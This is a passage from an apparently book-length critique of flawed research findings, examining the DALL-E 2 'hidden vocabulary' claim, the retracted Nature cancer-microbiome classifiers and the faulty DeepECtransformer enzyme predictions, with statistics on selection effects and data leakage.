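In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) asked the model for pictures that should contain writing, with prompts such as "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles." They then entered the gibberish from the pictures as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced images of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced images of birds. Daras and Dimakis suggested that the farmers were discussing birds that interfered with their vegetables. A picture of two whales talking about food contained something close to "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", which produced images of seafood.

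They also combined the bird phrase with another phrase from the farmers prompt, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which seemed to mean bugs or pests. When they put "eating" between the two, some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs. When they asked for the bird phrase in different styles, such as a cartoon, they mostly got birds but sometimes flying insects.

Daras and Dimakis reported that the bug phrase produced bugs in only about half the images and mostly other animals in the rest. They also reported that some strings produced random images and that finding robust ones took a lot of experimentation. They called their study of the vocabulary "very preliminary".

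Daras first announced the work in a Twitter thread, where he made the bolder claim of a "secret language". After criticism the title became "hidden vocabulary", and Daras and Dimakis kept that wording when they presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop later that year. The Decoder largely accepted the finding, while Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand* reported the objections under a headline that still presented the results as a mystery. The Conversation doubted that there was a secret language and mentioned a similar fuss over Facebook chatbots in 2017.

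### Ordinary explanations

As The Conversation pointed out, DALL-E 2 could not reply that it didn't understand a prompt, so it drew something for any input. CLIP converts every string, however absurd, into a list of numbers, and some of those lists will be close to the list for a familiar subject.

Tokenization makes this more likely, because an invented word breaks into pieces that also occur in real words. "Apoploe" may split into "apo", "plo" and "e", according to *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, an article in The Batch newsletter. The Conversation noted that the word resembles Apodidae, the scientific name of the swift family. Captions of bird photographs often include scientific names, and a two-word phrase in mock Latin looks like one. The Batch article suggested that the fragments of the bug phrase might appear with bugs about half the time in the training data and with other animals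 the rest of the time, which would explain the mixed pictures.

This explanation is plausible, but critics looked for a bird name because they had already seen the images of birds, and "apo" also begins "apology" and "apostle". A better test would have been to make up new words from pieces of bird names and check whether they also produced images of birds.

Some of the gibberish may also have been misspelling. Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, repeated the whale prompt until he got legible text, which read "Evve waeles". He thought this was either nonsense or a corruption of "whales", and that Daras "got lucky" with his own whales, according to IFLScience's *Text-to-Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims*. If a misspelling of "whales" still produces images of whales, that would show only that the model tolerates typing errors.

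### How selection produces a vocabulary

The paper doesn't give the number of strings that Daras and Dimakis tried, which matters because the more strings they tried, the more would look like words by chance. Suppose that 5% of random strings happen to give consistent pictures and that a researcher tries 60 of them (both figures are invented). On average, 60 × 0.05 = 3 of the strings will look like words, and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. A reader who sees only the three successes can't tell this result from a real vocabulary.

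Selection explains how someone could find such strings, but the strings can still give consistent results. CLIP's text network was fixed, so a given string always produced the same numbers, and the random steps came later. If those numbers were close to the ones for birds, they were close on every run. Getting birds again from the same prompt therefore shows that the first birds were not due to chance in the random steps. It does not show that DALL-E 2 had assigned the string a meaning, just as OPERA's repeat measurement could not reveal the badly connected cable.

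The scoring was also loose. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" came from a picture of farmers talking about vegetables but produced images of birds, which could have counted as a miss. The paper treated it as a hit because farmers might talk about birds, but they might equally talk about insects, weather, tractors or dogs. When the phrase produced flying insects in some styles, the paper described the concept as "something that flies". Copying the garbled text also involved some judgement. Daras's tweet, as quoted in HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*, has "vesrreaitars", whereas the paper has "vesrreaitais".

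The combined prompt is weaker evidence than it looks. "Eating" is an ordinary English word, and a model asked to draw birds eating something will often draw insects, whatever the last phrase is. Swapping the two phrases would have been a better test, because pictures of bugs eating birds are rare.

### What remained after the criticism

Hilton found that adding "3D render" to the bug phrase gave undersea creatures and rocks. He thought the results looked "a lot more like stochastic, random noise, than a secret DALL-E language", Vice reports, but he conceded that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" gave birds every time. According to HotHardware, Daras replied that the strings worked in easy prompts but not in hard ones, and that they didn't need to work every time. That is a fair defence of a fragile effect, but it makes the claim of a hidden vocabulary hard to refute, because any prompt that fails can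 be called a hard one.

The AI researcher Joscha Bach (2022) accepted that the bird phrase worked and said it was not a hoax, but he called its connection to the writing in the pictures spurious. DALL-E 2 assembled letter shapes into text-like patterns and produced different "secret words" each time. On this account, a random string can produce pictures of birds without being the word for birds in a hidden vocabulary.

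Daras and Dimakis held a similar view. They conjectured that the strings were adversarial examples for CLIP, meaning that CLIP's numbers for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" happened to be close to its numbers for "bird". If so, the effect was real but had an ordinary cause.

According to The Conversation, none of the explanations was complete. For example, removing single letters from the gibberish spoiled the pictures in very specific ways. Tokenization could explain some of this, since deleting one letter can change how the whole word splits into tokens.

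### A test that would have settled it

The claim has two parts. The first is that some gibberish prompts reliably produce pictures of one subject. The second is that gibberish from DALL-E 2's own pictures does this more often than other gibberish, and that its meaning fits the picture it came from. Only the second part would justify calling that gibberish the model's vocabulary.

To test both, a researcher could take the first legible caption from each of 100 pictures and fix that list before looking at any results. A control set would contain 100 random strings with similar lengths and letters. The researcher would generate ten pictures from every string, and people who had not seen the prompts would label what each picture showed. A string would count as consistent if, say, eight of its ten pictures got the same label.

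If 5% of both sets passed, the captions would be no better than random strings. If 20% of the captions passed against 5% of the random strings, the gap would be more than three times its standard error. To test whether the pictures fit the original prompts, the labellers could look at each string's pictures and try to pick the prompt that had produced the string from a list that also included several unrelated prompts. Pictures of birds would then count as a match for the prompt about farmers only if people picked that prompt without knowing the answer.

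### Later work on made-up words

Other researchers have since run similar tests on other image models. Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, began with the well-known finding that most people call a spiky shape "kiki" and a round one "bouba". They used a fixed rule to build 648 nonsense words, half from letters with "sharp" sounds, such as "kitaki", and half from letters with "round" ones, such as "bodubo". They had Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, draw an object for each word and used CLIP to score how spiky the objects were. A sharp-sounding word outscored a round-sounding one 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

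People noticed the difference too, though not strongly. Given two pictures and two words, they matched them correctly 73% of the time for "kiki" and "bouba" and 55% for other pairs. *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models* (2025) later found less evidence of the effect. One version of CLIP could tell the shapes apart using English adjectives but did no better than chance with made-up words, while another favoured round shapes for every type of word.

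*Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. Fraser built 200 nonsense words from English sound clusters, such as "cr-" and "-oid", and compared them with 100 random pronounceable words and 50 strings of consonants. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 16 pictures for each. A word's consistency score is the share of its pictures whose closest match among all 5,664 pictures, as measured by CLIP, came from the same word.

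| Type of word | Number of words | Average consistency | Words with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from English sound clusters | 200 | 0.37 | 7 |
| Random but pronounceable | 100 | 0.21 | 2 |
| Unpronounceable consonants | 50 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Known words, such as "mushroom" | 4 | 0.67 | 1 |

If the words had no influence on the pictures, the average score would be about 0.003. Even strings of consonants therefore influence the pictures to some extent, although at least half of them scored zero or close to it. The results also let us quantify the selection argument, at least for this model and this strict standard. Since 2% of random words had a perfect score, someone who tried 60 of them would have a 70% chance of finding at least one that did.

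Both of the perfect random words turned out to be real. "Gopis" are milkmaids in Hindu tradition, and "Coxen" is part of the name of an Australian parrot. Fraser also disqualified four of the seven built words, including "crashor" and "groomus", because they contain real words such as "crash" and "groom". The remaining three were "crashax", which produced off-road vehicles, "broomix", which produced a cartoon character in the style of Asterix, and "snudgeoid", which produced robots. The same rule should have excluded "crashax" and "broomix", which contain "crash" and "broom". That leaves only "snudgeoid", which ends like "android". Fraser regards the three as new concepts that the model constructed from sound patterns, but familiar word fragments explain the results at least as well.

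### Does the same thing happen in language models?

Language models can also respond systematically to text that looks like nonsense. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a computer search to turn ordinary sentences into garbled strings from which two models could still recover the original. Five other models were given the strings and asked questions about the content. They answered 80% of the questions correctly, compared with 98% for the original sentences and 54% for a control that shuffled the words and added stray symbols. On simple arithmetic problems, the figures were 54%, 88% and 27%, in the same order.

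However, the garbled strings relied on tokens from the original sentences and were not a separate language. One string made from a sentence about a share price still contained "stock", "price", "last" and "20%". When Duan and colleagues removed tokens one at a time, the ones left over from the original sentence tended to matter most. When they barred the original tokens from the search, performance fell considerably.

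In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched instead for readable instructions unrelated to the task, then tested the best ones on held-out questions. With the largest of four models, the irrelevant instructions averaged 73% across seven benchmarks, against 68% for a method that tunes instructions to the task. With the other three models, they fell just short of the best ordinary method. A search through many odd prompts can therefore find real effects, if fresh data confirm them. But these effects depended heavily on the model and benchmark, whereas a word in a vocabulary should keep its meaning across uses.

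The later work supports the first part of Daras and Dimakis's claim, that models respond in regular ways to text that people find meaningless. Familiar fragments account for much of this behavior. None of these studies tested the second part, because none used strings copied from a model's own pictures.

Outsiders can no longer run that test on DALL-E 2, which OpenAI removed from its API on 12 May 2026, according to Notebookcheck. Newer image models produce little gibberish to copy. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) lists scores of 98.8 and 94.8 out of 100 for one recent model on two benchmarks of writing text in images. Researchers could instead try the experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which still garbles its captions and which anyone can download.

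## Cancer classifiers built on microbes that were not there

In March 2020 Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues at the University of California San Diego reported in *Nature* that tumours contain microbes and that the mixture differs by cancer type. They trained models that could apparently identify a patient's cancer from microbial DNA alone. In a university press release, Buschman (2020) wrote that the study "may change how cancer is viewed, and diagnosed."

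The strange results were less visible here than in the double pendulum and DALL-E 2 cases, because the headline result was the models' accuracy. They were in the lists of microbes the models relied on most, which included a shrimp virus and a microbe from hydrothermal vents.

### What the study did

The data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection of genetic data from more than 10,000 patients with 33 types of cancer. To sequence a tumour, a laboratory breaks its DNA into short fragments, and a machine turns each fragment into a string of letters called a read. Researchers normally study the atlas's human reads, but the San Diego team kept the reads that did not match the human genome and looked for microbes among them. Poore (2021) recalled in *Diagnosing cancer by microbial signatures*, an account for general readers, that the work took six months on a supercomputer and that the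 team attributed 2.5% of the data to microbes on average.

A program called Kraken compared each leftover read with a database of microbial genomes, producing counts of 1,993 genera (groups of closely related species) across 17,625 samples. The team adjusted the counts for technical differences between laboratories, then trained a model for each cancer to tell it from all the others. The study reported a distinctive microbial signature in 32 of the 33 cancers, and most of the models were 95 to 100% accurate, according to *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023). Other models separated tumours from normal tissue for 15 cancers and identified 20 cancers from microbial DNA in blood.

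Some of the microbes were ones a doctor would expect. Inside Precision Medicine's *Microbial DNA in Blood Points to Cancer Type* mentioned human papillomavirus (HPV) in head and neck cancers and *Faecalibacterium*, a gut bacterium, in colon cancer. Knight co-founded Micronoma to develop a commercial test based on the blood results, and by August 2023 the company had raised $17.5 million and received a Breakthrough Device designation from the US Food and Drug Administration, according to MDedge's *The Long, Controversial Search for a ‘Cancer Microbiome’*.

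### How the team dealt with contamination and odd microbes

The team knew that bacteria from skin, air and laboratory chemicals can get into a sample. The atlas had no contamination controls, so the team had to find the contaminants by calculation. *Pan-cancer analyses reveal cancer-type-specific fungal ecologies and bacteriome interactions*, a later study by some of the same researchers, explains the principle. If a chemical adds roughly the same amount of bacterial DNA to every sample, that DNA makes up a larger share of the DNA in samples that have little of their own. A genus whose share rises as the total DNA concentration falls is therefore probably a contaminant.

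The team made several versions of the data, discarding up to 92.3% of it in the strictest. But too strict a threshold also removed bacteria that live in the colon.

This method can detect microbes that contaminated the sample, but it is poorly suited to detecting human DNA misclassified as microbial. That DNA comes from the patient, so its share wouldn't necessarily rise when the sample contains little DNA.

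In his account for general readers, Poore doesn't name any of the odd microbes, but he argues that microbes have adapted to extreme temperatures and pressures and so might survive in tumours too. The team addressed the oddities more directly in a reply to critics, *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024; Poore had changed his surname). They wrote that implausible assignments would probably remain a challenge for the whole field for some time, and that such problems did not automatically invalidate the 2020 conclusions. On this view, the signal labelled "shrimp virus" may be real even though the label is wrong.

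### Why the list of microbes alarmed critics

Abraham Gihawi of the University of East Anglia and two colleagues examined the models trained on the most strictly decontaminated data. The table gives some of the top predictors they listed in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* (Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer, 2023).

| Cancer | Top predictor | Where it normally occurs |
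|---|---|---|
| Adrenal | *Hepandensovirus* | Crustaceans |
| Bladder | *Leucothrix* | Seaweed |
| Cervical | *Velarivirus* | Grapevines |
| Colon | *Tritimovirus* | Cereals |
| Prostate | *Ignicoccus* | Hydrothermal vents |
| Melanoma of the eye | *Thalassomonas* | Diseased coral |

Some predictors made sense. The top predictor of liver cancer was the genus that contains the hepatitis B virus, which causes the disease. But in the adrenal model, one of the most accurate, the crustacean virus had an importance score of 9,431, compared with 973 for the next-highest microbe.

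Unlike the pendulum program's unnamed variables, these predictors have names that can be wrong. A column headed *Hepandensovirus* is supposed to count a particular virus. If that virus is not in the tumours, the model must be using something else.

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, a larger group that included Steven Salzberg of Johns Hopkins University, treated the implausible names as a reason to examine the data rather than as a fatal flaw in themselves. They found two separate errors.

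### Human DNA counted as bacteria

The first error came from human reads among the leftover reads. A human read can fail to match the reference genome because it is of poor quality, because the tumour has mutated, or because the reference is incomplete. Gihawi and colleagues compared the leftover reads from 1,255 samples of bladder, breast, and head and neck cancer with a newer, complete human genome and found a further 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample, on average.

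In the 2020 study, such reads had gone to Kraken, which assigns a read to a microbe if the two share an identical stretch of at least 31 letters. The database held 59,974 microbial genomes. Many of the bacterial genomes were unfinished drafts, and some drafts contain human DNA that their makers sequenced by accident and labelled as bacterial. Kraken counted a human read that matched this DNA as bacterial, because the database had no human genome for it to match instead.

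Even slight contamination of a database can cause many false matches. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* that the stray human sequences are usually repeats, which occur many times in the human genome. A single repeat in one bacterial genome can match tens or even hundreds of thousands of reads from one tumour.

Gihawi and colleagues reprocessed 156 of the bladder samples with a stricter human filter and a database that contained the human genome and, for bacteria, only finished genomes. The counts for the three genera that had seemed most abundant fell sharply.

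| Genus | Reads per sample, 2020 study | Reads per sample, re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

The re-analysis changed both the filter and the database, so these figures don't show which change made the difference. An experiment on one bladder tumour was more decisive. The group used the original study's human filter and compared the leftover reads with all 10,270 *Streptococcus* genomes that were public in 2016, including drafts. Kraken's successor assigned 1,434,287 pairs of reads to *Streptococcus*, but 98.1% of the matching reads were human. When the group added the human genome to the database and changed nothing else, the count fell to 10,792 pairs, and with finished bacterial genomes only, it was one pair.

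A known-answer test would have exposed this error: run human DNA with no bacteria in it through the whole procedure, and any bacteria reported are false positives. Everything needed for this test was available in 2020, since the atlas was built using human reference genomes to sort its reads.

### A separate tag for each cancer

The falsely detected bacteria do not fully explain why the models were so accurate, because a model can only tell cancers apart if the data differ between them. The second error could have created such differences.

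Several centres had sequenced the atlas's samples, and their equipment and procedures left differences unrelated to cancer. The team removed these batch effects in two steps, which *Gene-Microbiome Co-expression Networks in Colon Cancer* describes. A tool called Voom first converted each count into a logarithm of reads per million, and a procedure called supervised normalisation then adjusted the results for technical differences. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Voom adds half a read to every count:

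value = log₂[(count + 0.5) ÷ (total reads + 1) × 1,000,000]

A count of zero becomes about −1 in a sample with one million total reads and about −3 in a sample with four million (both totals are hypothetical). So two samples with no reads from a virus can have different values for it after the first step, and the second step can widen the difference.

In the real data, normalisation gave most adrenal tumours an unusually low value for *Hepandensovirus*, although none of them had any reads from the virus. Of the 17,625 samples, 17,624 had no reads from it, and the remaining one had two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours had exactly the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower.

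A one-line classifier can therefore label a sample "adrenal cancer" whenever the value is 3.078874655 or less. (Gihawi and colleagues print the inequality the other way round, but only this direction fits their description.) This rule flags 148 samples, of which 71 (48%) are adrenal tumours and 77 are not. Those 71 are 90% of the 79 adrenal tumours in the data. Adrenal tumours make up only 0.4% of all samples, so a flag raises the chance of adrenal cancer about a hundredfold, even though the rule is based on a virus that none of those tumours contained.

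The same rule shows that an accuracy of 95 to 100% means little for a rare cancer. The rule makes 85 mistakes (77 false alarms and 8 missed tumours), so its accuracy is 99.5%. A program that always answers "not adrenal cancer" makes 79 mistakes, so its accuracy is slightly higher.

In their earlier letter, Gihawi and colleagues had pointed out that only five of the 33 models trained on the strictest data were significantly more accurate than this kind of baseline. That test is harsh for rare cancers, and the one-line rule fails it too, even though the normalised value clearly contains information about which samples are adrenal tumours. The more serious objection is that this information can't have come from the virus.

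Gihawi, Ge and colleagues selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero. They replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalised values and ran the original team's code on them. The resulting models correctly identified a median of 94% of the tumours of each type and correctly rejected a median of 90% of the others. For 14 of the 32 cancers, they performed at least as well as the published models.

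Gihawi and colleagues said that they did not know exactly where the normalisation had gone wrong. The original team replied that they had never given the procedure the cancer types, but acknowledged that sequencing centres and hospitals were unevenly spread across the cancers. The cancer type could therefore have entered the data indirectly. If one hospital supplied most of the adrenal tumours, adjusting for that hospital would shift all their zeros by a similar amount, and a classifier could then identify the cancer from the shift. This would resemble the white bench in the leaf example, except that a step intended to remove the hospital's effect would have added it to the data.

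The size of the shift hardly matters, because the models worked by finding thresholds, and a threshold can separate two groups of numbers however close together they are. According to the critics' letter, the team nevertheless argued in a first reply that a difference of 0.006 in the normalised *Hepandensovirus* values was not significant.

Error analysis would have caught this mistake quickly, because all but one of the raw counts behind the adrenal model's top predictor were zero.

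### The original team's defence

In February 2024 Sepich-Poore and colleagues published a re-analysis which concluded that each cancer does have its own microbes and that the finding held when the methods were changed.

The researchers who built the classifiers first searched their database for human sequences and found some in only 583 of 59,963 genomes, about 1%. When they removed every genus with an affected genome, the classifiers performed about as well as before. They argued that the critics had found fewer microbes because the critics had filtered the reads with a human reference genome that did not exist in 2020.

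But the share of affected genomes is a poor guide to the damage, because one repeat can collect so many reads. The explanation about filtering is also a concession on the main point, because if a better human filter removes the reads that had counted as *Streptococcus*, those reads were human. The team's own figures also fell, from 2.5% of all reads in 2020 to 0.08% in its later study of fungi. The finding that the classifiers still worked is more substantial, but it does not show what they were detecting.

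The team did run simulated human DNA reads through one of its procedures, four years late, and found that only 0.003% of them matched a microbe. But the test used the smaller database that the 2020 study had used to check its results, not the one behind its main analysis. Even at that rate, the bladder samples, which averaged about 300 million reads each, would contain an average of about 9,000 false microbial reads. In the critics' re-analysis, the most abundant genus in those tumours averaged 447 reads.

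The second argument concerned normalisation. Sepich-Poore and colleagues divided the samples by sequencing centre and trained models on raw and normalised counts within each. Both kinds of model performed equally well and relied on similar microbes. This is good evidence that the raw counts also contain information about the cancer type. It is weaker evidence that the published models were sound, because they pooled all the centres. Within one centre, an adjustment for the centre is the same for every sample, so it can't help a model tell one cancer from another.

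Even within a centre, the site that supplied the tissue can also help predict cancer type. Gihawi, Wood and colleagues, in *The Landscape of Microbial Associations in Human Cancer*, predicted cancer type from the site's code alone, with a median area under the curve of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model could therefore do very well by recognising a hospital's characteristic contamination. This doesn't prove that the models did so, but good performance within a centre can't rule it out.

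Sepich-Poore and colleagues also scrambled the cancer labels and confirmed that performance collapsed. Scrambling breaks any link between the data and the labels, whether it comes from biology or from a hospital, so this control could not distinguish the two explanations either.

Their third argument was a new analysis, in which they filtered the reads against several human genomes, cleaned the database and kept only well-supported species. A model then sorted tumours into 24 cancer types with a balanced accuracy (the average across types) of 79%, and blood samples with 75%. Always guessing the most common type would have been right about 9% of the time.

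These figures are impressive, but the team's model also reached 92% on RNA data from a Canadian centre, which is suspicious. Ge and colleagues point out that the atlas's laboratories captured RNA by a chemical tail that bacterial RNA mostly lacks, so any bacteria in those data are almost certainly contaminants. Viral RNA can have such tails, which may account for part of the score, but the rest probably reflects something about the laboratory or the hospital.

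### Can a zero carry information?

Austin and Korem, who had both signed that reply, later made a narrower argument. In *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features* (2025), they showed that it is not always an error when a column of zeros becomes predictive.

Their example was the centred log-ratio, which adds a tiny amount to every count, divides each count by the sample's geometric mean and takes the logarithm. It processes each sample separately, without using labels. If samples from sick people have a higher geometric mean than samples from healthy people, a microbe with zero counts in every sample will get lower values in the sick, because the same tiny amount is divided by a larger number. Its column will therefore separate the two groups. The column contains real information about the rest of each sample, but none about the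 absent microbe.

Austin and Korem reproduced the effect for three of the critics' four examples, including *Hepandensovirus*. They also objected to the experiment on the empty table, because the critics had filled it with normalised values that could legitimately summarise the rest of each sample.

Austin and Korem are right that a predictive zero doesn't prove leakage. But their mechanism would normally give different values to samples with different contents, so it is hard to see how it alone could give 71 tumours the same value to nine decimal places. And if the rest of the sample is largely misclassified human reads, the mechanism gives little reason to trust the classifiers. Austin and Korem said that they were not validating the 2020 study or its normalisation, and that they had not ruled out leakage.

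Salzberg (2025), in *Reply to Austin and Korem*, called Austin and Korem's argument a straw man and challenged them to replicate a link between kidney cancer and *Thiorhodospira*, a bacterium from a Siberian soda lake. Neither point is fully convincing. Austin and Korem had warned against giving such values any biological meaning, and the 2023 paper had said that either of the two errors it identified was enough to invalidate the study. The database error, which Austin and Korem left out of their analysis, is the better established of the two.

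### The retractions

*Nature* retracted the study on 26 June 2024. By then other papers had cited it 610 times, according to Retraction Watch. According to the notice, expert reviewers considered the criticisms and the authors' responses, and confirmed that some findings were affected and the corresponding conclusions "are no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction, four months after publishing a paper that said their original conclusion was valid. The notice does not specify which error was decisive.

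Because the team had shared its tables openly, critics could find the errors, but more than a dozen other studies had already built on the data. One of them, published in *Nature Communications* in 2022, used the normalised values to predict patients' survival and response to drugs. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025) explain in their *Retraction Note* that they re-analysed their data with an updated procedure after the *Nature* retraction and could not reproduce their results. They withdrew the paper in December 2025.

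Another dependent study had proposed a 15-microbe signature of survival in breast cancer. Its model included *Methanothermus*, a microbe that lives at very high temperatures. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues found no reads from it.

### Which cancers do carry microbes?

Ge and colleagues extended the re-analysis to all 5,734 whole-genome samples then in the atlas, from 25 types of cancer. Half of the 2020 study's counts were at least 56 times too high, and 5% were more than 9,000 times too high.

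The stricter method still found microbes where doctors would expect them. Of 64 cervical tumours, 50 had more than 1,000 reads from some strain of HPV, whereas only one of the 66 non-tumour samples had that many from HPV-16, the most common strain in the tumours. The group also found *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach cancer and *Bacteroides fragilis* in rectal cancer. The atlas therefore contains some microbial signal, and careful filtering does not remove all of it.

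The new data also had oddities, including baker's yeast in 2,312 samples and a virus that infects plant fungi among the more abundant species. Ge and colleagues attributed the yeast to contamination in sequencing centres, and Salzberg told The Microbiologist that yeast is "one of the most common contaminants in sequencing labs". The paper noted that the virus had no known link to human disease. Ge's group reported no evidence of a community of microbes in any of the cancers.

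Gihawi, Wood and colleagues used a different collection of tumours, from 8,908 patients in England with 22 types of cancer. Its batch effects were small enough that the data did not need the kind of correction that had caused the problem in 2020. They again trained one model per cancer, and only the colorectal model did significantly better than always predicting no. When it flagged a tumour as colorectal, it was right 95% of the time. The figure was 45% for oral cancer and 39% for cancers of the upper digestive tract, and the median across all the models was 18%.

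That ranking makes biological sense, because the mouth and gut are full of bacteria and most other organs are not. Colorectal tumours also stood out in the corrected atlas data and in a third international collection, and 52 microbial groups distinguished them in all three datasets. Of the 85 genera that marked colorectal cancer in the atlas, 69 also did so in the English data.

A more limited blood test may still be possible. In the international collection, 34 of the 52 colorectal groups also appeared in blood at different rates in colorectal patients than in people with other cancers. A screening test would have to separate colorectal patients from healthy people, which that comparison did not attempt.

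## Implausible enzyme functions published as new findings

In November 2023, *Nature Communications* published a study in which a model assigned chemical functions to more than 450 poorly understood proteins of *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium. Some of these labels were as odd as the shrimp virus in the cancer study, but they were part of the main result rather than one entry in a long list of predictors. Microbiologists later judged 54% of the assignments they checked to be inconsistent with existing evidence.

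### How biologists number enzyme functions

An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. Biologists classify these reactions with Enzyme Commission (EC) numbers, which have four parts running from general to specific. In EC 2.7.1.83, the 2 stands for enzymes that move a chemical group from one molecule to another. The 7 means the group contains phosphorus, the 1 means it attaches to an alcohol group on the receiving molecule, and the 83 means that molecule is pseudouridine, a component of RNA. A prediction can have the first three parts right but the molecule wrong.

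Establishing a protein's function in the laboratory is slow, so biologists usually infer it from a similar protein whose function they know. At most 15% of the proteins in UniProt, the most widely used database of protein functions, are linked to experimental data, according to estimates cited in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025).

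Similarity between proteins can be a misleading guide to function because genes duplicate, producing copies called paralogs. One copy may keep its original function while the other takes on a new one, and a few changed amino acids (the units of a protein chain) can be enough to alter the reaction. A model trained on known functions can assign them to related proteins, but some of those may be paralogs that do something else. The model has even less evidence to use when nobody knows what any member of a protein's family does.

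### Three laboratory tests

*Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) described a model called DeepECtransformer. A transformer is a type of neural network that learns how the positions in a sequence relate to one another. This one takes a protein's amino acid sequence, scores each of 2,802 EC numbers, and assigns every number that scores above a threshold. If none does, the program looks for a known enzyme with a similar sequence and copies its number.

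The team randomly split 22 million enzymes from UniProt, using 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Their baseline was DIAMOND, a program that searches for similar sequences. On about two million test enzymes, 97.1% of DeepECtransformer's labels were correct, compared with 98.1% of DIAMOND's. But DeepECtransformer found 95.2% of the correct labels, while DIAMOND found only 58.7%. Some of that gap may come from the data, since DIAMOND appears to have searched 226,325 enzymes, whereas DeepECtransformer was trained on about 18 million.

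The team then ran the model on 1,569 *E. coli* proteins with little experimental evidence about their function. It labelled 464 of them, 390 with complete four-part numbers. The researchers took the complete predictions that only the new model had made, kept those for proteins likely to dissolve in water, and picked three at random, one from each of three broad classes. They produced each protein in bacteria, purified it and mixed it with the ingredients of the predicted reaction, and colour-change measurements showed activity in all three.

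| Protein | Predicted function | Model's score | Measured activity (units per mg) | Activity of a known enzyme (units per mg) | Verdict in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YgfF | Glucose 1-dehydrogenase | 0.63 | 305.55 | 205.70 | Correct |
| YjdM | Phosphonoacetate hydrolase | 0.61 | 139.85 | 60 | Uncertain |
| YciO | L-threonylcarbamoyladenylate synthase | 0.91 | 0.0705 | 0.0056–0.0111 | Refuted |

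Kim and colleagues presented the 464 as predictions and wrote that such predictions need experimental validation. KAIST, the South Korean university where most of the team worked, was less careful and announced that the model "was used to discover 464 enzymes".

The highest-scoring prediction, for the protein YciO, was wrong. Thomas (2025) recounts in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* that Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist at the University of Florida, noticed the error because she had studied YciO more than a decade earlier. It was partly luck that a protein she knew well was among the three chosen.

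### How YciO failed

The function predicted for YciO belongs to another *E. coli* protein, TsaC. TsaC combines threonine, bicarbonate and ATP, the cell's energy carrier, in the first step of making t⁶A, a chemical modification found on some transfer RNAs. Transfer RNAs match the genetic code to amino acids when cells build proteins.

YciO and TsaC are probably paralogs, and most of the amino acids at TsaC's active site, where the reaction takes place, also occur in YciO. The training sequence most similar to YciO already had TsaC's label. Kim and colleagues checked which parts of YciO the network weighted most heavily and found a pattern typical of enzymes with the predicted function. They took this as a sign that the network had identified a functional region. But a paralog can keep much of that region after its function has changed, so the check could not distinguish YciO from TsaC.

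Genetic evidence against the prediction had been in print for 14 years. In *The universal YrdC/Sua5 family is required for the formation of threonylcarbamoyladenosine* (2009), El Yacoubi, Lyons and colleagues, with de Crécy-Lagard as senior author, tested whether YciO could replace TsaC, then known as YrdC. They used yeast that lacked its own version of the *tsaC* gene and therefore had no t⁶A. Adding *tsaC* from *E. coli*, or the corresponding gene from another bacterium or a methane-producing microbe, restored the modification, but adding *yciO* did not.

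They then tried to delete *tsaC* from *E. coli*. Reports conflicted on whether the bacterium could live without it, so the team gave different strains a spare gene on a small ring of DNA and used a virus to bring in the deletion. Strains with a working spare produced 120 to 500 colonies per attempt. Strains with *yciO* as the spare or with an empty ring produced none in at least five attempts. Harmless mutations transferred easily into the same strains, so the method was working.

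These bacteria also had their own copy of *yciO*. If YciO did TsaC's job in living cells, losing *tsaC* should not have killed them. An earlier project that deleted *E. coli* genes one at a time had removed *yciO* but never obtained a strain without *tsaC*.

*Synergistic use of plant-prokaryote comparative genomics for functional annotations* (Gerdes et al., 2011) summarised these results and described a short sequence signature that separates the TsaC family from the YciO family. A biologist searching the literature for *yciO* could have found both the experiments and a quick way to check the label.

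The laboratory measurement still needs an explanation. Kim and colleagues found that YciO was at least six times as active as the corresponding enzyme from *Bacillus subtilis*. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues compared YciO with *E. coli*'s own TsaC and calculated that YciO was about 20,000 times less active. If both ratios were right, *E. coli*'s enzyme would be more than 100,000 times as active as the one from *B. subtilis*, yet the *B. subtilis* gene can replace *tsaC* in living *E. coli*. The measurements are therefore probably not comparable, and it would be unwise to rely on either ratio.

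De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that YciO may retain a trace of its ancestor's activity. Contamination is another possibility, because Kim and colleagues produced YciO in *E. coli*, which makes TsaC. If YciO is 20,000 times weaker than TsaC, one part TsaC in 20,000 would give the same reading. Neither explanation undermines the genetic evidence, because a protein can carry out a reaction weakly in a test tube without having that role in the cell.

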